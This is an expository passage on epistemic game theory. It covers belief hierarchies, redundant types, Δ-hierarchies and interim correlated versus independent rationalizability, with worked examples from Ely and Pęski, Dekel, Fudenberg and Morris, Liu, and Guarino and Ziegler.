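The same method works outside ordinary games. Nicolò, Salmaso and Saulle (2026), in *Rationalizable Behavior in Matching with Externalities*, apply it to markets in which people care about how others are matched as well as their own partners. Two people who consider leaving their current partners must guess how everyone else will respond. Nicolò and colleagues eliminate unreasonable guesses round by round, and prove that a stable matching always exists under the guesses that remain. Common belief in rationality, applied to pairs, justifies the elimination.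 Stability also requires correct beliefs about the actual matching.

In their example, three brothers compete for one job. The employer prefers the oldest, then the middle brother, then leaving the job vacant, and last the youngest. The oldest most wants the job to stay vacant, but would rather take it himself than see either brother get it. The first round eliminates the guess that the employer hires the youngest. The oldest might still hope that the job stays vacant if he turns it down, but the employer and the middle brother would both rather see the middle brother hired, so the second round eliminates that guess too. The oldest therefore takes the job.

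## Ely and Pęski's example: how the choice of basic states matters

A belief hierarchy omits information a player has about anything outside S, even when that information affects what the player should do. Types with the same hierarchy, which earlier sections treated as copies, can therefore have different rationalizable actions. Ely and Pęski (2006) give an example in *Hierarchies of belief and interim rationalizability*.

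### Two type spaces with the same hierarchy

There are two states of nature, +1 and −1. In what we can call the *single-type space*, Ann and Bob have one type each, and both types give each state probability ½. In the *two-type space*, each player's type is +1 or −1, all four combinations of types are equally likely, and the state is the product of the two types.

| Ann's type | Bob's type | State | Probability |
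|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | ¼ |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | ¼ |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | ¼ |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | ¼ |

If Ann's type is +1, she considers Bob's two types equally likely. The state equals Bob's type in this case, so she gives each state probability ½. If her type is −1, the state is the opposite of Bob's type, but the probabilities are the same. The same reasoning applies to Bob, so all four types have the same first-order belief, with probability ½ on each state.

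Ann's second-order belief therefore puts ½ on the pair (+1, ½) and ½ on (−1, ½), as in the single-type space. Both of Bob's types have this second-order belief too, so the beliefs also coincide at the third order and every higher order. In both spaces, the players are commonly certain that each state has probability ½.

The two spaces differ in what Ann would believe if she learned Bob's type. In the two-type space she would know the state, whereas in the single-type space she already knows Bob's type and this gives her no information about the state. The two-type space works like an encrypted message, where Bob has a random key and Ann has the state encrypted with that key. Each part is uninformative alone, but together they reveal the state. The redundant types in the section on Mertens and Zamir don't reveal the state even together, because each player gives high demand probability 0.7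 whatever the other's type is.

### Which actions are rationalizable

Each player chooses a, b or c. In state +1 the players want to choose the same action out of a and b, and in state −1 they want to choose different ones. Action c is safe. The game is symmetric, and the table gives a player's own payoff.

| | Other plays a | Other plays b | Other plays c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a in state +1 | 1 | −10 | −10 |
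| a in state −1 | −10 | 1 | −10 |
| b in state +1 | −10 | 1 | −10 |
| b in state −1 | 1 | −10 | −10 |
| c in either state | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ely and Pęski use *interim rationalizability*, under which Ann can have any conjecture about how Bob's action depends on his type, as long as it involves only actions that are rationalizable for him. But given his type, she must treat his action as independent of the state.

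Bob has only one type in the single-type space, so his action can't vary with the state. If he plays a, Ann's action a gives her 1 or −10 with equal probability, an average of −4.5. Her average is also −4.5 if he plays b, and it is −10 if he plays c. Her action b does equally badly, so c is the only rationalizable action.

In the two-type space, suppose both players choose a when their type is +1 and b when it is −1. The state is +1 when their types match and −1 when they differ, so their actions match exactly when the state is +1. Both always earn 1, and neither gains by deviating, so this is an equilibrium. Exchanging a and b gives another equilibrium, and there is a third in which everyone plays c. All three actions are therefore rationalizable for every type.

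Economists already knew that redundant types can create new equilibria by helping players coordinate, as when both watch the same coin toss. Ely and Pęski point out that this coordination never changes which actions are rationalizable. In their example, redundant types do change which actions are rationalizable, because they let a player's action vary with the state.

### An action that the universal type space excludes

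The universal type space has only one type for each hierarchy. In the working-paper version, Ely and Pęski explain that Ann's and Bob's hierarchies together determine what Ann would believe about the state if she learned Bob's hierarchy, except in cases of probability zero. When the players are commonly certain that the states are equally likely, they must play c in the universal space, just as in the single-type space.

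In another of their games, the universal space excludes an action for every type. The players choose among a, a′, b and b′, and the game is again symmetric.

| | Other plays a | Other plays b | Other plays b′ | Other plays a′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a in either state | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| a′ in either state | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| b in +1, or b′ in −1 | −9 | 0 | −9 | −9 |
| b in −1, or b′ in +1 | −9 | −9 | 0 | −9 |

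Ann can guarantee herself an average payoff of 0 by tossing a coin to choose between a and a′. Action b never gives her more than 0, so it is a best reply only if she is certain that Bob plays b in state +1 and b′ in state −1. In that case, her expected payoff from a is the probability she assigns to +1 minus the probability she assigns to −1, and her expected payoff from a′ is the negative of that. One of the two is therefore better than b unless she considers the states equally likely. The same reasoning applies to b′ and to Bob.

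So b or b′ can be rationalizable for Ann only if she gives each state probability ½ and is certain that b or b′ is rationalizable for Bob. The same condition applies to Bob, with the roles reversed. Repeating the argument leaves only the hierarchy in which it is commonly certain that both players give each state probability ½. But the universal space has only one type of Bob with this hierarchy, so Ann can't expect his action to vary with the state, and neither b nor b′ is rationalizable for anyone. In the two-type space, both actions are rationalizable for every type, because there is an equilibrium in which type +1 plays b and type −1 plays b′.

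Ely and Pęski qualify Brandenburger and Dekel's argument that assuming a commonly known information structure loses no generality. They accept the argument for a model of beliefs about beliefs, but show that assuming the universal type space is commonly known loses some generality in a model of behaviour.

### Hierarchies of conditional beliefs

To fix this, Ely and Pęski record what a player would believe about the state after learning the other's type. Ann's first-order belief is a probability distribution over these conditional beliefs. Her second-order belief is a joint distribution over her conditional beliefs and Bob's first-order belief, and the higher orders continue in the usual way. Ely and Pęski call the result a *Δ-hierarchy*.

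Dekel, Fudenberg and Morris (2007) give an intermediate case in *Interim correlated rationalizability*. Each player again has two equally likely types, but the state is now +1 with probability 2/3 when the types match and 1/3 when they differ. The ordinary hierarchies are the same as before. In their game, Ann chooses U or D and Bob chooses L or R. If Ann plays D, she always gets 0.6. If she plays U, she gets 1 when Bob plays L in state +1 or R in state −1, and 0 otherwise. Bob always gets 0, so both of his actions are rationalizable.

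Suppose Ann would give +1 probability q if she learned Bob's type. Her highest possible expected payoff from U against that type is then the larger of q and 1 − q. The last column shows the average of these values over Bob's types.

| Type space | Ann's probability for +1 if she learned Bob's type | Highest expected payoff from U |
|---|---|---|
| Single-type | ½ | ½ |
| Intermediate | 2/3 or 1/3, equally likely | 2/3 |
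| Two-type | 1 or 0, equally likely | 1 |

If D's payoff is 0.6, U is rationalizable in the intermediate and two-type spaces but not in the single-type space. If it is 0.8, U is rationalizable only in the two-type space. These two games therefore distinguish all three spaces. The middle column gives the first-order part of each Δ-hierarchy.

Ely and Pęski prove in general, for two-player games on a Polish S, that two types with the same Δ-hierarchy have the same rationalizable actions in every game, and that two types with different Δ-hierarchies have different rationalizable actions in some finite game. Every Δ-hierarchy also belongs to some type in some type space.

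The first claim holds because Ann's expected payoff from a pair of actions, given Bob's type, depends only on her conditional belief about the state. A map that preserves these conditional beliefs therefore preserves rationalizable actions. An ordinary morphism can average the conditional beliefs when it merges types, as it does when it merges Bob's types +1 and −1. To prove the second claim, Ely and Pęski add a side bet for Ann to an existing game. As with U, the most she can expect from the bet depends on how well Bob's action could track the state. It also depends on which actions are rationalizable for him in the original game, and through them on higher-order beliefs.

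Types +1 and −1 in the two-type space have the same Δ-hierarchy, so they have the same rationalizable actions in every game. Δ-hierarchies therefore still merge types that differ only in their labels. They replace the set of basic states S with Δ(S), the set of possible conditional beliefs. The constructions for Polish spaces then provide a universal type space on Δ(S).

An analyst could in principle elicit a Δ-hierarchy without mentioning types. Ely and Pęski suggest asking a player, for any given set of actions the opponent might use, which joint distributions of states and opponent's actions the player could face. The analyst learns the first order of the hierarchy from the player's answer, and the next order by asking about the opponent's answer.

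Conditional beliefs can also jump where ordinary beliefs change smoothly. Suppose types are numbers in [−1, 1]. If Ann's type t is nonzero, she considers Bob's types t and −t equally likely, and the state is the product of the signs of the two players' types. Type 0 is certain that the other player is also of type 0 and gives each state probability ½. As t approaches 0, the types' beliefs approach those of type 0. But learning Bob's type would reveal the state to Ann if her type is nonzero, and would tell her nothing about it if her type is 0. In the game above, a, b and c are all rationalizable for every nonzero type, but only c is rationalizable for type 0.

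### Letting the action vary with the state

Dekel and colleagues keep the ordinary hierarchy and change the solution concept. Under *interim correlated rationalizability*, Ann's forecast is a joint distribution over Bob's type, the state and Bob's action. It must be consistent with her beliefs about his type and the state, and give each of his types only actions that have survived elimination for that type. Bob's action can be correlated with the state even given his type. Dekel and colleagues call the version that requires independence here *interim independent rationalizability*, and for two players it is the concept Ely and Pęski use.

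In the single-type space, Ann may now believe that Bob plays a in state +1 and b in state −1, which makes a her best reply. The opposite belief makes b her best reply, and c is her best reply if she expects Bob to play c. All three actions are therefore rationalizable in both type spaces.

Ann doesn't have to think that Bob knows the state, since something missing from the model might influence his choice. We can see this by splitting each player's single type in two, by whether the player intends to play a or b. Ann's a-type expects to face Bob's a-type in state +1 and his b-type in state −1, and her b-type expects the reverse. Relabeling a as +1 and b as −1 gives the two-type space. Dekel and colleagues use the same construction for games in general, pairing each type with each of its rationalizable actions. Interim correlated rationalizability therefore allows exactly the actions that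 the independent version allows in at least one type space with the same hierarchy.

Dekel and colleagues prove that two types with the same hierarchy have the same rationalizable actions under their concept. In the first round, Ann can combine her beliefs about the state with any conjecture about how Bob's action varies with it, so only her first-order belief matters. In the second round, the actions Bob has left depend on his first-order belief, so Ann's second-order belief is enough, and so on. To transfer Ann's forecast from one type to another with the same hierarchy, we group Bob's types by their lower-order beliefs and average the forecast of his action within each group, separately for each state. This preserves the joint distribution of the state and Bob's action, and therefore Ann's expected payoffs.

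Dekel and colleagues use a bet to illustrate a drawback of this freedom. Two states are equally likely, and this is common certainty between the players. If both players bet, Ann wins 3 from Bob in one state and loses 3 to him in the other. Betting costs 1 whether or not the other player bets, and a player who doesn't bet gets 0. If Bob's decision can't vary with the state, Ann's expected winnings before the cost of betting are zero, so she shouldn't bet. But under interim correlated rationalizability, she may believe that Bob bets exactly when she would win. She then expects a net gain of ½ × 2 − ½ × 1 = ½. Bob may believe the same about her, so both may bet even though their beliefs about the state come from a common prior.

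Dekel and colleagues defend such forecasts as subjective. Robert Aumann had argued that in games with several opponents, what one player expects of a second may depend on what he expects of a third, even if those two act independently. Dekel and colleagues treat nature as one more player. They regard a type space as a partial description of a situation, so a modeller shouldn't have to list every influence that could connect Bob's choice with the state. Common certainty of rationality and of the type space then leads to exactly the correlated version. The independent version also requires the players to be commonly certain that only types connect actions with the state.

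That assumption is reasonable if the modeller designed the players' information, as in a laboratory experiment where each player receives one of the two signs and nothing else. It is harder to defend if the types only summarize what firms know about a market. Dekel and colleagues report that the two versions agree when a higher action by one player makes higher actions more attractive to the others, as in the email game. The versions also agree in two-player games where each player knows their own payoffs, and whenever the correlated version leaves a single action.

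*Interim correlated rationalizability in large games* extends the correlated version of rationalizability to populations so large that no individual affects the overall outcome. In this model, a state of the world determines how characteristics and beliefs are distributed in the population. A theory of behaviour lists the possible actions for each combination of characteristics and beliefs. The rationalizable actions form the largest theory consistent with everyone being rational and certain that all others follow it. Ely and Pęski's independence condition fits this setting less well, because the model describes only distributions and cannot represent correlation between individual players' beliefs. If higher actions by others make higher actions more attractive, the model has a largest and a smallest equilibrium, which bound the rationalizable actions. The equilibrium is then unique exactly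 when every player has a single rationalizable action for each belief.

### Redundant types as a missing parameter

Liu (2009), in *On redundant types and Bayesian formulation of incomplete information*, traces the problem to the choice of S. Under a mild condition called separativity, any type space with redundant types corresponds to one without them on a larger set of basic states, and taking marginals of the new hierarchies gives back the old ones. Liu argues that redundant types can change equilibrium predictions only because the players are uncertain about something the analyst left out of S.

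In the two-type space, we can let the missing parameter be the sign that Ann receives. A basic state then consists of the original state and this sign. Ann's two types now differ at the first order, because each is certain of a different sign. Bob's types differ too, because type +1 is certain that the sign equals the original state, and type −1 is certain that the sign is the opposite of the original state. Each player's two types therefore have different hierarchies. If we ignore the sign, every type still gives each original state probability ½.

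Liu advises analysts to use a type space without redundant types unless they suspect that they have misspecified S. Liu's *Correlation and common priors in games with incomplete information* (2015) shows that every partition model splits into a unique non-redundant model and a unique correlating device that tells no individual player anything new. In Ely and Pęski's example, the non-redundant model is the single-type space, and the correlating device hands out the two signs. Unlike a Δ-hierarchy, an enlarged S requires the analyst to specify the missing parameter, even if it corresponds to no obvious fact about the world. But an enlarged S can also distinguish types that a Δ-hierarchy merges.

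This matters for equilibrium even when there is no uncertainty about payoffs. *On the Existence of Reduced-Form Representations* (Rivera Mora, 2025) uses an example of Aumann's in which each of two players can yield or insist. If both yield, each gets 6. If only one insists, that player gets 7 and the other gets 2. If both insist, each gets 0. Suppose a mediator chooses at random, with equal probability, among the three combinations in which at least one player yields, and privately tells each player what to do. A player told to yield thinks the other is equally likely to yield or insist, so yielding gives 4 on average and insisting gives 3.5. A player told to insist knows that the other will yield, so insisting gives 7 and yielding gives 6. Both therefore obey, and each gets 5 on average. Without the mediator's messages, no equilibrium or lottery over equilibria gives both players 5.

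The payoffs are commonly known, so S has a single member, and all types have the same ordinary hierarchy and the same Δ-hierarchy. Neither hierarchy reflects the mediator's messages. Rivera Mora therefore extends the basic states with labels that don't affect payoffs. Hierarchies that include beliefs about these labels determine equilibrium payoffs in a broad class of games between an informed and an uninformed player, including all such games with finitely many actions.

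### Types that exist only in another player's mind

A type space can also contain types that the analyst doesn't think anyone has. In *Capturing Misalignment*, Guarino and Ziegler (2025) give an example in which Ann is certain that it will rain in Paris tomorrow, certain that Bob is certain of this, and so on at every order. Bob is certain that it won't rain and certain that Ann agrees with him. They call this *misalignment*, because each player's beliefs about the other's beliefs don't match the beliefs the analyst attributes to the other.

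An ordinary type space for this situation needs four types. Ann's rain type is certain that Bob has a rain type, and Bob's dry type is certain that Ann has a dry type. The analyst thinks that Ann has the rain type and Bob has the dry type. The other two types are included only because a player believes in them. The type space contains states at which Ann has her rain type and Bob has his dry type, since ordinary types can have false beliefs about each other. But nothing in it distinguishes the two types that the analyst attributes to the players from the other two.

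If we keep only the two types that the analyst considers real, the set of states isn't belief-closed, because Ann gives probability zero to Bob's dry type. Guarino and Ziegler prove that a set of states is misaligned exactly when it isn't belief-closed. To make such a set usable, they give each player a separate belief-closed type space, which represents the hierarchies in that player's mind. The smallest space for Ann contains her rain type and Bob's rain type, and the smallest one for Bob contains the two dry types. Guarino and Ziegler show that a unique smallest space always exists for each player.

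They classify the resulting collections of type spaces by whether all players have the same space and whether any space contains types beyond those the analyst started with. An ordinary type space is the special case in which the players share one space with no added types. In the rain example, the spaces differ and both contain added types. To find where a player is certain of an event, the analyst applies the usual certainty operator within that player's space, then keeps only the part of the result that involves the types attributed to the players.

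Guarino and Ziegler apply this framework to Milgrom and Stokey's theorem, which rules out purely speculative trade under a common prior. They prove a version for misaligned players, but trade can occur when the spaces differ and contain added types, even if the theorem's assumptions, suitably adapted, hold. They acknowledge that an analyst could get the same predictions from an ordinary type space by keeping only the relevant types at the end. They still consider separate spaces worthwhile because they show which differences between the players' pictures of each other make the trade possible.
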